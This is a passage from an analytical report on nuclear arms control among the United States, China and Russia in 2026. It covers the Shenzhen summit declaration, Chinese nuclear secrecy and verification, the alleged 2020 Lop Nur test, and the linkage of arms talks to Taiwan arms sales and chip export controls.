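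That promise of dialogue is the declaration's only nuclear commitment. It sets no date and names no negotiators. It does not mention limits or reductions, New START's ceilings, nuclear tests, missile defence, no first use or artificial intelligence. Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit With Nuclear Arms Control* reports that Xi proposed regular high-level exchanges and a crisis communication channel at the meeting, but the declaration includes neither.

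The text is weaker on disarmament than the statement the three countries made with Britain and France in January 2022. Kimball notes in Arms Control Today that the earlier statement had the same sentence about nuclear war and also expressed a wish to make progress towards "a world without nuclear weapons". Kimball also notes that the P5 process has run since 2010 without tangible results on arms control. The new text adds a promise of talks among the three largest nuclear powers alone.

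The day before the summit, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Trump, Xi, and Putin's nuclear moment* (2026) suggested that a commitment by the leaders, with clear directives to start expert dialogues, would be a significant outcome. Zhang's *What Xi, Trump, and Putin Should Agree on in Shenzhen* (2026) similarly argued that one day was too short to negotiate numbers but long enough to agree on principles and tell experts to begin. The leaders made the commitment but published no directives or principles for negotiation.

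#### The request for a cut of 2,000

On the morning of the summit, Trump told Fox News that he would love China to stop building nuclear weapons. He said the Chinese had replied that they would stop, but asked whether the United States would reduce its arsenal "by 2,000 weapons," as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Trump did not say who had made the request or when. On the flight home, he said that a country with 4,000 nuclear weapons would find it very hard to give up half of them, according to Reuters' *Trump says nuclear arms limits with China, Russia will be very hard*. The two remarks are consistent, but both come from Trump.

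If the account is accurate, China has offered a freeze in return for a specific American cut. It also named a figure in 1982, when it told a UN session on disarmament that the United States and the Soviet Union should halve their nuclear arsenals before it would join talks. A cut of 2,000 today would leave the United States with about 1,700 warheads, fewer than the 1,770 it now deploys, and nothing in reserve. Russia would still have 4,400. No American president is likely to accept that unless Russia makes a similar cut, so the deal would have to include all three countries.

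In the statement Xinhua released before the meeting, Xi called for the complete prohibition and destruction of nuclear weapons. He did not repeat China's usual position that it will not negotiate until the United States and Russia have made deep cuts. The Arms Control Association noted the omission, which could be flexibility or a courtesy from the host. Mao Ning had plainly stated that refusal a month earlier, and no Chinese official is known to have withdrawn it.

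#### Since the summit

On 20 November Russian deputy foreign minister Sergei Ryabkov said there were no grounds to expect formal arms control talks soon, either with the United States or among all three countries. He said that, as he understood it, China's position had not changed. He called the declaration a possible starting point but told the news agency Interfax that nuclear risks could not be separated from the other factors affecting strategic stability. Russia would therefore bring other military technologies into the dialogue, and China has complaints about Golden Dome and forward-based missiles. A dialogue on "nuclear risks" could easily become an argument about the agenda.

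Chinese foreign minister Wang Yi said the three governments would keep coordinating at working level, Reuters reported. Kimball wrote in December that there were still no negotiations with Russia or China in any format. Trump and Xi are next due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami later in December, their fourth meeting this year. *Shenzhen Gave The Arms Race Its First Brake Since New START*, an opinion article in Eurasia Review, is more hopeful than most assessments, but one of its criteria for success is that the three governments name negotiators in Miami.

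## Why China guards information about its forces

American officials complain that nobody outside China knows enough about its nuclear forces. In arms control, transparency means how much a state lets others learn about its weapons, including their number, location and readiness for use. A state can publish such facts without a treaty, but its rivals will want some way to check them. Kristensen and colleagues note that China keeps secret both the size of its arsenal and much of the infrastructure that supports it.

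### The trade-off between transparency and security

Political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that monitoring must reveal enough to catch cheating, but not so much that it gives the monitoring state a military advantage. Inspectors who confirm that a base holds no banned missiles may also learn how to attack it.

Their model has two states, one that might secretly build weapons and one that watches for this. In slightly simplified form, the first state will keep an agreement if

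[p + d(1 − p)] × R ≥ p × G − c.

p is the chance that a secret weapons effort succeeds in a given period, and d is the chance that monitoring detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. R is the largest reward the other state can offer for compliance, G is the gain from having the new weapons, and c is the cost of the effort. The left side is the reward a cheater can expect to lose, either because monitoring detects the effort or because the finished weapons become known. The right side is the cheater's expected gain.

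Others have to watch a state more closely if it can arm faster. Suppose R is 20, G is 60 and c is 1. If a secret effort has a 10 per cent chance of success in each period, monitoring must have at least a 17 per cent chance of detecting it. If the chance of success is 20 per cent, the required chance of detection rises to 44 per cent.

An arms agreement requires a minimum level of monitoring. There is also a maximum, above which the monitoring state would gain more by using what it learned to attack or to compete in an arms race than by keeping the agreement. If the minimum is higher than the maximum, no agreement is possible.

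Saddam Hussein's Iraq is one of Coe and Vaynman's main cases. It had suspended its weapons of mass destruction programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The office that had concealed those programmes also handled Saddam's personal security, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, which contributed to the 2003 invasion. Secrecy is therefore weak evidence of cheating when a government has other reasons to fear inspectors.

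The INF Treaty's negotiators found a level of monitoring that both sides could accept. The United States gave up its demand for inspections anywhere at any time and devised a sensor for one missile factory that could identify banned missiles as they left without revealing the technical details of other types.

The trade-off is worse for closed states and for weapons kept alongside other military secrets, and both conditions apply to China. Its DF-26 missile can carry a nuclear or a conventional warhead, so anyone inspecting the nuclear force would also learn about conventional missiles meant for a regional war. Inspections can also expose weaknesses, which gives a government a reason to refuse them however many warheads it has. Britain resisted inspections between the world wars partly because its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low. In early 2024, US intelligence reported that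 corruption had left some Chinese silos with lids that would not open properly for a launch.

Coe and Vaynman chose three periods of history to test their theory, too few to show how often the trade-off decides the outcome. In a later book, Vaynman emphasises domestic politics, arguing that leadership changes or social unrest can make rivals more willing to sign agreements. If so, a change of leadership in Beijing could matter as much as better monitoring technology.

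### How secrecy protects a small force

Disclosure is more dangerous for a country with a small force than for one with a large force. It might, for example, allow an attacker to destroy 90 per cent of a country's launchers instead of half.

| Launchers that survive an attack | Force of 700 | Force of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Without disclosure (50 per cent destroyed) | 350 | 50 |
| With disclosure (90 per cent destroyed) | 70 | 10 |

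If an attack destroyed 90% of a country's launchers, a country that started with 700 would have 70 left, enough to devastate the attacker. A country that started with 100 would have ten, and missile defences might stop most of what those could fire. The government with 100 launchers would have good reason to refuse a rule that the government with 700 could accept.

Keeping the total secret can also help. An attacker that knows a country has 100 launchers, and has located all 100, can plan to destroy every one. If the total is secret, the attacker has to allow for launchers it has not found.

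The argument that secrecy helps China's forces survive an attack is strongest for the positions of mobile launchers, which an attacker could target directly. It is weaker for silos, whose positions anyone can find on satellite images, though China still gains by hiding which of them contain missiles. An attacker that aimed two warheads at each of the 320 silos in the new fields would need 640. If it knew which 100 were loaded, it would need only 200.

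Protecting its nuclear forces from attack is a poor reason for China to hide its total number of warheads, at least today. Kristensen and colleagues judge that no adversary could stop China from retaliating with some of its missiles, because China can disperse its launchers in tunnels across vast mountain areas. Publishing the total would not reveal where those launchers are.

### Secrecy during the build-up

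If secrecy makes up for small numbers, China should need it less as its arsenal grows. China now has about 475 launchers for intercontinental missiles. If all of them were loaded and an attacker destroyed 90 per cent, about 47 would survive, nearly five times as many as would survive from a force of 100.

Some analysts expect China to become more open as it grows more confident that its forces would survive an attack. *Inspections without Inspectors* (Morić and Korda, 2025) cites the Chinese scholar Wu Riqiang for the view that this confidence will make Beijing more willing to discuss nuclear risks. There is some evidence for this. China held arms control talks with the United States in November 2023 and gave some governments notice of its missile test in September 2024. But it did not notify Japan or the Philippines, which are much closer to China, and it did not follow up the talks.

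China has become more secretive about plutonium. It used to report its stock of separated civilian plutonium to the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear agency, but Kristensen and colleagues write that it has not done so since 2017. They cite an estimate that the two new reactors at Xiapu could yield over 330 kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium a year. At the amount per warhead implied by China's existing military stock, that might be enough for about 110 warheads a year, although some experts consider reactors of this type a very inefficient source of weapons plutonium.

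A figure for China's civilian plutonium would help other governments estimate how many warheads the country could build, but it would not help anyone find a missile, so the need to protect launchers cannot explain why China stopped reporting it. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a state that is arming without an agreement stays closed to monitoring. China's silence fits that pattern, and it began before China started building the new silo fields in 2020. The timing suggests but does not prove that China stopped reporting to hide a planned build-up.

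### The alleged test of June 2020

Secrecy also makes it hard for China to clear itself of an accusation. In February 2026, Thomas DiNanno of the US State Department accused China of conducting secret nuclear tests, including one on 22 June 2020, and of preparing for others with yields in the hundreds of tons. He said China had hidden its tests by decoupling, or setting off the explosions in a large underground cavity to muffle the shock. Liang (2026) notes in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* that the United States had never before directly accused China of violating its obligations as a signatory of the test-ban treaty. In 2019 the State Department had expressed only "concerns".

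#### What counts as a test

The nuclear powers still experiment on weapons components underground. The United States openly conducts subcritical tests, in which conventional explosives compress a small amount of plutonium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. The dispute is about slightly more powerful experiments that do start one. Jeffrey Lewis told NPR (*The U.S. claims China is conducting secret nuclear tests*, 2026) that the test ban treaty does not define an explosion, so China and Russia may believe it permits very small ones. Liang writes that all the negotiating parties understood the ban to cover any self-sustaining reaction. China says it has "never" done anything that violates the treaty, but that assurance would mean less if China read the treaty as Lewis suggests.

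#### The seismic evidence

On 17 February Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event about 720 kilometres away at Lop Nur, China's nuclear test site. NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026) reports that he said there was "very little possibility" that it was anything but an explosion. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. sheds light on its allegation of Chinese nuclear test* (2026) reports that six days later, in Geneva, he called it a "probable explosion".

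The test-ban treaty's organisation, the CTBTO, runs the station. It first said that its network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test that day. On 17 February, the CTBTO (2026) reported two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart. The two statements are compatible because the network can reliably identify explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, and both events were far below that level. The organisation said it could not determine the cause from these data alone. The locations it gave for the events are about 60 kilometres apart, though estimates for such weak signals are imprecise.

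NORSAR, a Norwegian organisation that monitors for nuclear tests, found one feature that supports the American account. The signal's compressional waves, which push and pull the ground along their path, were strong compared with its shear waves, which move the ground sideways. Explosions tend to show this pattern, but small earthquakes can show it too, especially when only one good station records them. NORSAR concluded that it could neither confirm nor refute the allegation.

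Other searches did not settle the matter. *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that geological databases showed no seismic event at the site that day. This is weak evidence, because the Kazakh station's signal was much weaker than the events such databases usually record. In *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (2026), the seismologist Ivan Kitov looked for missed events by comparing waveforms from different recordings. He lists three possibilities: the event was too small for the network, the data centre missed it, or it never happened.

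Decoupling could explain a weak signal. Liang cites a 2012 study by the US National Academies of Sciences, which found that a cavity in salt had once reduced the apparent yield of a test by a factor of 70, and that the factor in rock would be 20 to 40. China conducted its known tests at Lop Nur in granite and other rock, so a decoupled test of 300 tonnes there would look like one of about 8 to 15 tonnes. The network might detect blasts of a few tonnes or less near old test sites, where seismologists can compare new signals with recordings of past explosions, but proving that a nuclear weapon caused the tremor would be harder.

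Tests this small would have some military value. According to the same study, explosions below 100 tonnes can help with safety tests and simple low-yield weapons, and those between 100 and 1,000 tonnes can help improve warhead designs. The Pentagon believes China is probably seeking weapons with yields below 10,000 tonnes. But Kristensen and colleagues point out that China may already have a suitable warhead, or could adapt an existing one without new explosions. They also describe about a dozen new buildings and at least one new tunnel at Lop Nur, but say the construction does not prove that China plans nuclear explosions.

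The public evidence is consistent with a small nuclear test but does not establish one. The US government may have better intelligence, but it has not published any.

#### China's denial and the talks since

Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian called the accusation "completely groundless" and a pretext for the United States to resume its own tests. The suspicion is understandable because DiNanno made the charge immediately after recalling Trump's announcement that the United States would test "on an equal basis" with others, and Yeaw later named China and Russia as the standard for that comparison. Tong Zhao, a scholar of Chinese nuclear policy at the Carnegie Endowment, told AP that some American weapons scientists want to resume testing regardless of what other countries do. Zhao also said that proof of Chinese tests would severely damage China's reputation as a responsible nuclear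 power, which gives Beijing a strong reason to deny them.

Yeaw said China had refused to allow seismic stations as close to Lop Nur as those the United States permits near its own test site in Nevada. If so, the trade-off between transparency and security does not explain the refusal very well, because seismic stations measure ground tremors and would reveal nothing about missiles hundreds of kilometres away. They might, however, reveal more about permitted underground experiments than China wants others to know.

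By late April the United States had given China and Russia detailed proposals on transparency, risk reduction and nuclear testing, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*. American and Chinese officials continued to talk privately during the year on the sidelines of international gatherings. Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026) quotes a September *Wall Street Journal* report that the talks also covered China's growing arsenal.

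In early October, *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reported that the Trump administration was pushing for the two countries to visit each other's nuclear sites. The Shenzhen declaration in November did not mention such visits. The United States is also trying to improve its ability to detect nuclear tests without China's help. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) describes a U.S. experiment that imitated a decoupled test with conventional explosives.

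### Checking without inspectors

The United States and the Soviet Union checked compliance with SALT II mainly with satellites, without on-site inspections. Igor Morić of Princeton University and Matt Korda have proposed a scheme called cooperative technical means. It would require a state to leave its rival's satellites alone, as older treaties did, and to make its weapons visible to them on request.

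1. **Declarations.** Each government states how many launchers and deployed warheads it has and where they are, and gives notice of changes.
2. **Counting launchers.** Satellites count silos, which are hard to build in secret because digging just one of the American type removes about 1,100 cubic metres of earth. Bombers and mobile launchers carry painted codes that satellites can read. Crews may cover the codes on mobile launchers when they leave base on patrol.
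3. **Looking inside.** The checking side picks a silo, or a submarine in port, and a time. The owner opens the hatch as a satellite passes over.
4. **Counting warheads.** Crews uncover the front of a chosen missile so that a satellite can count the re-entry vehicles. Alternatively, the parties agree to count every missile of a given type as carrying a fixed number.
5. **Watching storage sites.** Radar satellites compare images taken on different days to detect vehicle tracks. The host can make tracks easier to see by covering access roads with compacted sand or laying metal chains across them.

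Image quality limits the third step. Commercial images with a resolution of 30 centimetres could not show whether objects in an open submarine tube were missile canisters or protective seals. Some American military satellites can distinguish details of 10 centimetres or less, which outsiders learned in 2019 when Trump posted a classified picture online. Even with images that sharp, a country could cheat by putting an inflatable dummy in an empty silo or a cover over a loaded missile.

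The fourth step would reveal how many re-entry vehicles a missile carries but not whether they are nuclear. The count would therefore give an upper limit on the nuclear warheads aboard the missiles checked. That is enough to enforce a ceiling, since a state has little reason to pass off dummies as real warheads.

#### Stored warheads

The method is weakest for stored warheads, which satellites cannot count. Morić and Korda acknowledge that satellites do not yet monitor sites continuously, so a state could move a few warheads unnoticed. They suggest that inspectors could first visit sites declared empty, where there would be few secrets to see, and satellites could then watch for signs of new use. At sites that hold warheads, the agreement would restrict large vehicles but leave the contents unregulated.

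This is a serious problem for any agreement with China, which stores nearly all its warheads. Satellites might at least confirm that the warheads remain separate from missiles, which would support China's no-first-use pledge. However, Kristensen and colleagues report that some of the new silo fields have underground facilities where China might store warheads. Moving a warhead from there to a nearby silo would produce far less traffic than bringing one from a distant depot.

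#### Why China might still object

Morić and Korda argue that their scheme would be politically easy for governments to accept because it needs no foreign inspectors on military bases. They hope that a non-binding version might attract China. But the scheme begins with countries declaring the numbers and locations of their forces, which China has always refused to do.

Opening silos on request would also show which ones are loaded. Checking only a sample would reveal less. If China declared that 100 of its 320 new silos held missiles, without saying which, and opened 20 chosen at random, about six should be loaded. If 200 of the 320 actually held missiles, about 12 or 13 of the 20 would be loaded, a result that would be unlikely if the declaration were true. The other side would learn the status of only those 20 silos, and China could move the missiles afterwards.

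China has rivals other than the United States, and Indian satellites might also see whatever it uncovered for American ones. Morić and Korda propose announcing short viewing windows over secure channels, which would reduce the risk but not remove it.

The State Department's judgement that Russia made no large-scale breach of New START's limits in 2024 has been cited as evidence that remote monitoring works. But American analysts had years of Russian data and inspection results to compare with their satellite images. They have no such record for China, so similar images of Chinese forces would support weaker conclusions.

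Coe and Vaynman suggest a neutral monitor that would report only whether a state was complying. The CTBTO could partly fill this role for nuclear tests, although it cannot yet send inspectors. But the CIA infiltrated inspection teams in Iraq, which gives governments a reason to doubt that such a monitor would stay neutral.

The UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR (2025), proposes "demonstrative verification", in which a state offers evidence of its restraint without waiting for a treaty. China could resume its plutonium reports or allow seismic stations near Lop Nur without showing an attacker where its missiles are.

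## Arms talks tied to Taiwan, chips and trust

Any method of checking China's forces, with or without inspectors, requires governments that are willing to meet. Their willingness often depends on disputes unrelated to nuclear weapons. Linkage means making progress on one issue depend on concessions on another. Compartmentalisation, the opposite practice, keeps arms talks going despite other disputes.

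### Keeping arms talks separate in the Cold War

According to the Federation of American Scientists, Washington and Moscow for decades kept nuclear talks separate from their other disputes on the grounds that the weapons were so destructive. In May 1972, two weeks before he was due in Moscow, President Nixon ordered the mining of North Vietnam's harbours, which Soviet supply ships used. Soviet leaders received him anyway, and the two governments signed SALT I and the ABM Treaty on 26 May. Nixon had earlier hoped to use Soviet interest in an arms agreement to get help in ending the Vietnam War, so the two governments kept the issues separate more out of shared interest than principle.

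Two Soviet invasions were exceptions to this pattern. President Johnson called off planned arms talks when the Soviet Union invaded Czechoslovakia in August 1968, and they did not begin until November 1969. In January 1980, days after Soviet troops entered Afghanistan, President Carter asked the Senate to postpone its vote on SALT II. The Federation says the Senate refused to ratify the treaty, but the Senate never voted on it. The treaty was already in trouble there, so the invasion may only have ended its remaining chances.

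### China's talks of 2023 and the break of 2024

In June 2023 Biden's adviser Jake Sullivan offered China nuclear talks "without preconditions", which in effect meant keeping them separate from the two countries' other disputes. On 6 November Sun Xiaobo, head of arms control at the Chinese foreign ministry, met Mallory Stewart, a US assistant secretary of state, in Washington. It was the two governments' first meeting on nuclear arms control in nearly five years, according to Kuramitsu's *China, U.S. Hold Rare Arms Control Talks* (2023).

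Stewart asked for more openness about China's nuclear forces and practical steps to reduce risks, including in space. *China and the United States Hold Consultations on Arms Control and Non-proliferation* (2023), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists a wider agenda that included the Non-Proliferation Treaty, nuclear security and export controls. The idea of exchanging notices of missile launches also came up, according to the Pacific Forum. The meeting ended with no specific result and no date for another. A senior US official told reporters the next day, "I wouldn't say we learned anything new from them". Nine days after the meeting, Biden and Xi agreed that their officials should continue the consultations.

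No second round of talks followed. *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales* (Liang, 2024) lists four arms packages that Washington approved over the next seven months for Taiwan, the self-governing island that China claims. They covered military electronics, aircraft parts and attack drones, and were worth about $1 billion in total. Congress added $2 billion in military financing. On 17 July 2024, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian announced that China would "hold off" on a new round because the arms sales had damaged the political atmosphere. He said Washington "must respect China's core interests" before talks could resume. The State Department replied that tying nuclear talks to Taiwan undermined strategic stability and made an arms race more likely.

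The arms sales may not have been the whole cause. *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2024* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2024) records Lin answering a question about American complaints, made over the previous few weeks, that China had declined another round and had not responded to US proposals. China had therefore been putting off the talks before it gave a public reason. Arms sales had also not kept China away in 2023. The Biden administration offered Taiwan military financing that August through a programme normally reserved for sovereign states, and Sun still came to Washington in November. Taiwan was probably a real grievance, but it was also a convenient reason to leave talks in which the United States mainly wanted information that China prefers to keep secret.

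The break left Washington without a channel for asking about China's build-up or seeking launch notices. Analysts quoted in Reuters' *China says it has halted arms control talks with US over Taiwan* (2024) called it a potentially serious setback because Russia was already refusing such talks. China lost a forum for pressing its own demands on no first use and missile defence, and it did not stop the arms sales, but it showed that it would attach conditions to nuclear talks. The break was only partial. China gave notice of a missile test that September, and in November Xi agreed with Biden that humans must control nuclear weapons.

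### Russia, New START and Ukraine

The United States was the first to link nuclear talks to Ukraine. Under Biden, American and Russian officials met three times for a strategic stability dialogue, which the United States broke off after Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, the Arms Control Association reports. A year later Putin suspended New START. Russia said that it would return to the treaty only if the United States ended its support for Ukraine, and that Britain and France would have to join arms control talks.

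Russian deputy foreign minister Sergei Ryabkov told the news agency TASS in 2023 that Moscow could not accept "so-called compartmentalization". He complained that it let Washington choose the subjects it cared about and set aside those that mattered to Russia. Two days before New START expired, he said that even a dialogue on strategic stability would need "far-reaching shifts" in American policy towards Russia.

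Russia linked arms control to the war in Ukraine only selectively. It ended inspections but promised to keep observing the numerical limits, which also restrained the United States. Ending inspections kept its strategic bases private in wartime. This mattered to Putin, who had accused the West of helping Ukraine attack Russian bomber bases while asking to inspect them. But Russia also lost its right to inspect American bases, and the United States kept arming Ukraine, though it could no longer check Russia's warhead numbers closely. When Putin offered in 2025 to keep the limits for another year, he asked only for similar American restraint, so linkage to Ukraine had not been a fixed principle for him.

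### Taiwan's weapons as a bargaining chip

In May 2026, after meeting Xi in Beijing, President Trump told Fox News that he was holding a $14 billion arms package for Taiwan "in abeyance" and that the decision "depends on China". He called the package "a very good negotiating chip". Taiwan had been waiting months for him to approve it, and it included missiles, anti-drone equipment and air defences. Deccan Herald's *Donald Trump makes a high-risk move to win over Xi Jinping* notes that he did not say what he wanted in return but had been pressing China to buy American aircraft and farm goods. By September he also wanted China to press Iran to reopen the Strait of Hormuz, according to Buckley and Chang Chien's *Diplomatic gambit*, but none of these aims concerned nuclear weapons.

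Acting Navy secretary Hung Cao gave Congress a second explanation, that the pause would preserve munitions for the war against Iran, according to Reason's *Why Has Trump Stopped Selling Weapons to Taiwan?* (2026). This is plausible, since the package consists largely of air defence ammunition, which US forces had used up quickly. The package was still on hold on 29 September, according to the Associated Press' *Taiwan says US arms sales to island are unchanged* (2026).

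If the arms sales stopped the nuclear talks in 2024, the pause in sales has removed much of the obstacle. So far China has held private meetings on nuclear testing and joined the promise of dialogue in Shenzhen, but it has not resumed the formal consultations. Trump could not offer a permanent halt, because American law requires the government to keep supplying Taiwan with weapons. The pause also hurts Taiwan. Ryan Hass, a former US National Security Council official, told Buckley and Chang Chien that China wants to prolong it so that Chinese forces improve faster than Taiwan's.

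### Chip export controls

Export controls forbid companies to sell certain goods abroad without a government licence. Since October 2022 the United States has used them to limit China's access to advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Chinese leaders regarded the controls as an attack on their country's rise. At talks on AI safety in Geneva in May 2024, Chinese officials tied progress to the removal of the controls, according to former Biden officials cited in The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026).

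The Trump administration says it does not bargain over export controls. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said after the Beijing summit that "we did not talk about chip export controls" (Reuters, *Chip export controls not major topic in China talks*). After the Washington summit in September, he said the United States had taken "off the table" all controls that were national security issues. But it had already bargained over one in the 2025 trade negotiations, when it agreed to suspend a rule that extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to any firm they owned by half or more (Hill, 2025, *White House Announces One-Year Suspension Of BIS Affiliates Rule*). The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025), the Commerce Department office that runs the controls, set the suspension to last until 9 November 2026 unless extended.

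On 16 November 2026, three days before the Shenzhen summit, the bureau acted to limit Chinese companies' renting of American chips in data centres outside China, which had been a way around the controls. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), an exporter now needs a licence for advanced chips if it knows they are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives a Chinese-owned company more than a set amount of computing power. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", equal to about 760 of Nvidia's H200 chips. The rule can also apply to chips already installed abroad if their owner later begins renting them to such a company. Exporters also need licences to send certain advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil.

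The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that rented foreign data centres would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027. The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026) cites the forecast and describes a tacit bargain in which Washington held off on new technology restrictions while China kept supplying critical minerals. China's foreign ministry said the rule "runs counter to the consensus" between the two sides. The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*.

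China could demand relief from the chip controls in return for restraint elsewhere, but each new control also gives it a reason to doubt American assurances. Its interest in relief may be weakening. The research firm TrendForce expects Chinese suppliers to take nearly 80 per cent of the domestic market for AI servers this year, and Beijing has capped purchases of the H200 even though Washington allows them. A government that expects to replace American chips has less reason to make concessions on nuclear weapons to get them. The forecast of heavy renting abroad suggests that China cannot yet replace American chips.

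### Whether either side can believe the other

A commitment is credible when the other side has good reason to expect that the government making it, or its successor, will keep it after circumstances change, which requires more than sincerity at signing.

China can point to American withdrawals from the ABM, INF and Open Skies treaties, each ordered by a later president than the one who signed the treaty. The United States can leave a treaty more easily than it can join one. If all 100 senators vote, 34 can block a treaty, and the Senate approved New START in 2010 by 71 to 26, six votes more than it needed. But presidents have left treaties without asking the Senate. When Carter ended the US defence treaty with Taiwan, as China had demanded, Senator Barry Goldwater challenged him in court, and in 1979 the Supreme Court dismissed the case without deciding who holds the power to end a treaty.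 China benefited from Carter's decision, but a president could leave a treaty with China just as easily.

A political promise doesn't need Senate approval, but the next president can drop it in a day. In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that "as long as you and I are in charge" the two countries would never have a problem, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Trump's term ends in January 2029. Congress can also undermine a president's understandings before then. The Senate's version of the annual defence bill would require allies such as Japan and the Netherlands to align more closely with American restrictions on selling chipmaking machines to China. Chinese officials regard any new control as a violation of the trade truce, according to Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant quoted in The Korea Times.

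American doubts about China begin with the secrecy of its nuclear programme and the dispute over alleged nuclear tests. In 1993 the United States imposed sanctions over Chinese missile parts sent to Pakistan, after China had promised to follow international guidelines on missile exports. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described China's deliveries of critical minerals under the trade truce as "satisfactory, but not excellent", according to The Straits Times' *US not in a hurry to extend China trade truce* (2026). Late mineral shipments are weak evidence of how China would treat an arms agreement, but American officials can at least count them, which they could not do with warheads in Chinese storage.

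Purges in the Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based missiles, are a further worry because leaders who cannot rely on their own officers' reports might unintentionally declare wrong figures. China replaced the force's commander and political commissar in 2023, and the Communist Party expelled the new commander in October 2025. The purges are much weaker evidence about whether Xi would keep a promise. China's commitments could last longer than American ones because its leadership faces no elections that might bring in a government with other views, but no independent court or legislature could hold it to them.

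These doubts matter most for agreements that require a state to give up something it cannot quickly recover, such as warheads it must dismantle, and much less for hotlines or launch notices, where a state loses little if the other side breaks the agreement.

### Where linkage has helped

The military contacts of 2026 are the best evidence that tying issues together can help. When Xi visited Washington in September, the two governments agreed on a package covering tariffs, drugs, Iran and a dialogue on AI. According to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible".

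The Crisis Communication and Prevention Working Group then met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* calls this the group's first meeting, but China's defence ministry counts it as the fourth, according to Global Times' *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels*. The ministry is right that the group is older, since South China Morning Post's *China-US tension* reported on a similar group, then new, in October 2020. The Pentagon said in November that both sides saw a need for practical ways to communicate, but gave no details of any agreement.

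Chinese and US officers also discussed safety at sea and in the air in Hawaii in May, soon after the Beijing summit, and again in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). These talks are part of a series that began in 1998, so the summits don't fully explain them. The agreement to conclude a memorandum is a clearer result of the better political climate.

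Disputes over Taiwan can also close crisis channels, which the American and Chinese militaries most need when relations are bad. In August 2022 China suspended a military hotline with the United States after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. The two countries agreed to restore it in November 2023 but have made little use of it since.

The chip rule was a modest test of whether the new contacts could continue through a dispute. The Shanghai talks opened on schedule two days after its release, and Xi met Trump the next day. Xi raised Taiwan there, and Trump said the United States did not support its independence, according to Global Times (2026). Approving the $14 billion arms package would be a harder test, and Trump has so far avoided doing so.

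The trade truce shows how a bargain can last between governments that distrust each other. Trump and Xi agreed in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025 that the United States would cut tariffs and China would keep exporting rare earths, the metals used in magnets and electronics. Each side can see within weeks whether the other is complying and can retaliate at once. Both would be much harder under an agreement on hidden warheads. China has also used the truce to reduce its exposure. The Straits Times' *How China has expanded its economic toolkit during its trade truce* (2026) lists new legal powers for countermeasures and guidance that state-funded data centres should use only Chinese AI chips.

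The truce now runs until 10 January 2027, and the public can comment on the chip rule until 19 January. The two governments will therefore be arguing over tariffs, minerals and chips in the same weeks they could be arranging the nuclear dialogue they promised in Shenzhen.

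## What China has joined and what it has refused

Despite its quarrels with Washington, China has signed or ratified more than 20 multilateral arms control treaties, according to its State Council Information Office. They cover subjects including biological weapons, landmines, nuclear safety and the registration of space objects. The test ban would restrict China's development of nuclear weapons, but none of the treaties limits how many it may have. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control* notes that China has always preferred multilateral treaties and has consistently rejected cuts to its own arsenal.

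### Kinds of framework

A multilateral framework is a standing arrangement among three or more states that sets rules or procedures on a shared issue. Only some are binding. The table shows the main kinds, with bilateral channels for comparison.

| Kind | Who takes part | What participants must do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal treaty | Any state that ratifies it | Obey binding rules, enforce them at home and sometimes admit inspectors | Chemical Weapons Convention |
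| Suppliers' club | Exporting states that the existing members admit | Control exports of listed goods through their own laws | Nuclear Suppliers Group |
| United Nations process | All UN members, or experts from some of them | Attend and negotiate, with no further duty until they accept a text | Expert groups on weapons in space |
| Political declaration | States that endorse it | Keep a public promise that has no legal force | Hague Code of Conduct |
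| Bilateral channel | Two states | Whatever the two have agreed | Launch notices between China and Russia |

Whether an agreement is legally binding is a poor guide to how much it constrains its members. The Biological Weapons Convention is a binding treaty but has no inspectors. Membership in a suppliers' club isn't legally binding, but it can stop a state's companies from making profitable sales.

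### The record

| Framework | China's position |
|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Joined in March 1992 as a nuclear-weapon state |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Joined in 1984 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Original member, 1997 |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | Signed in September 1996 but has not ratified |
| Arms Trade Treaty (exports of conventional weapons) | Joined in July 2020 |
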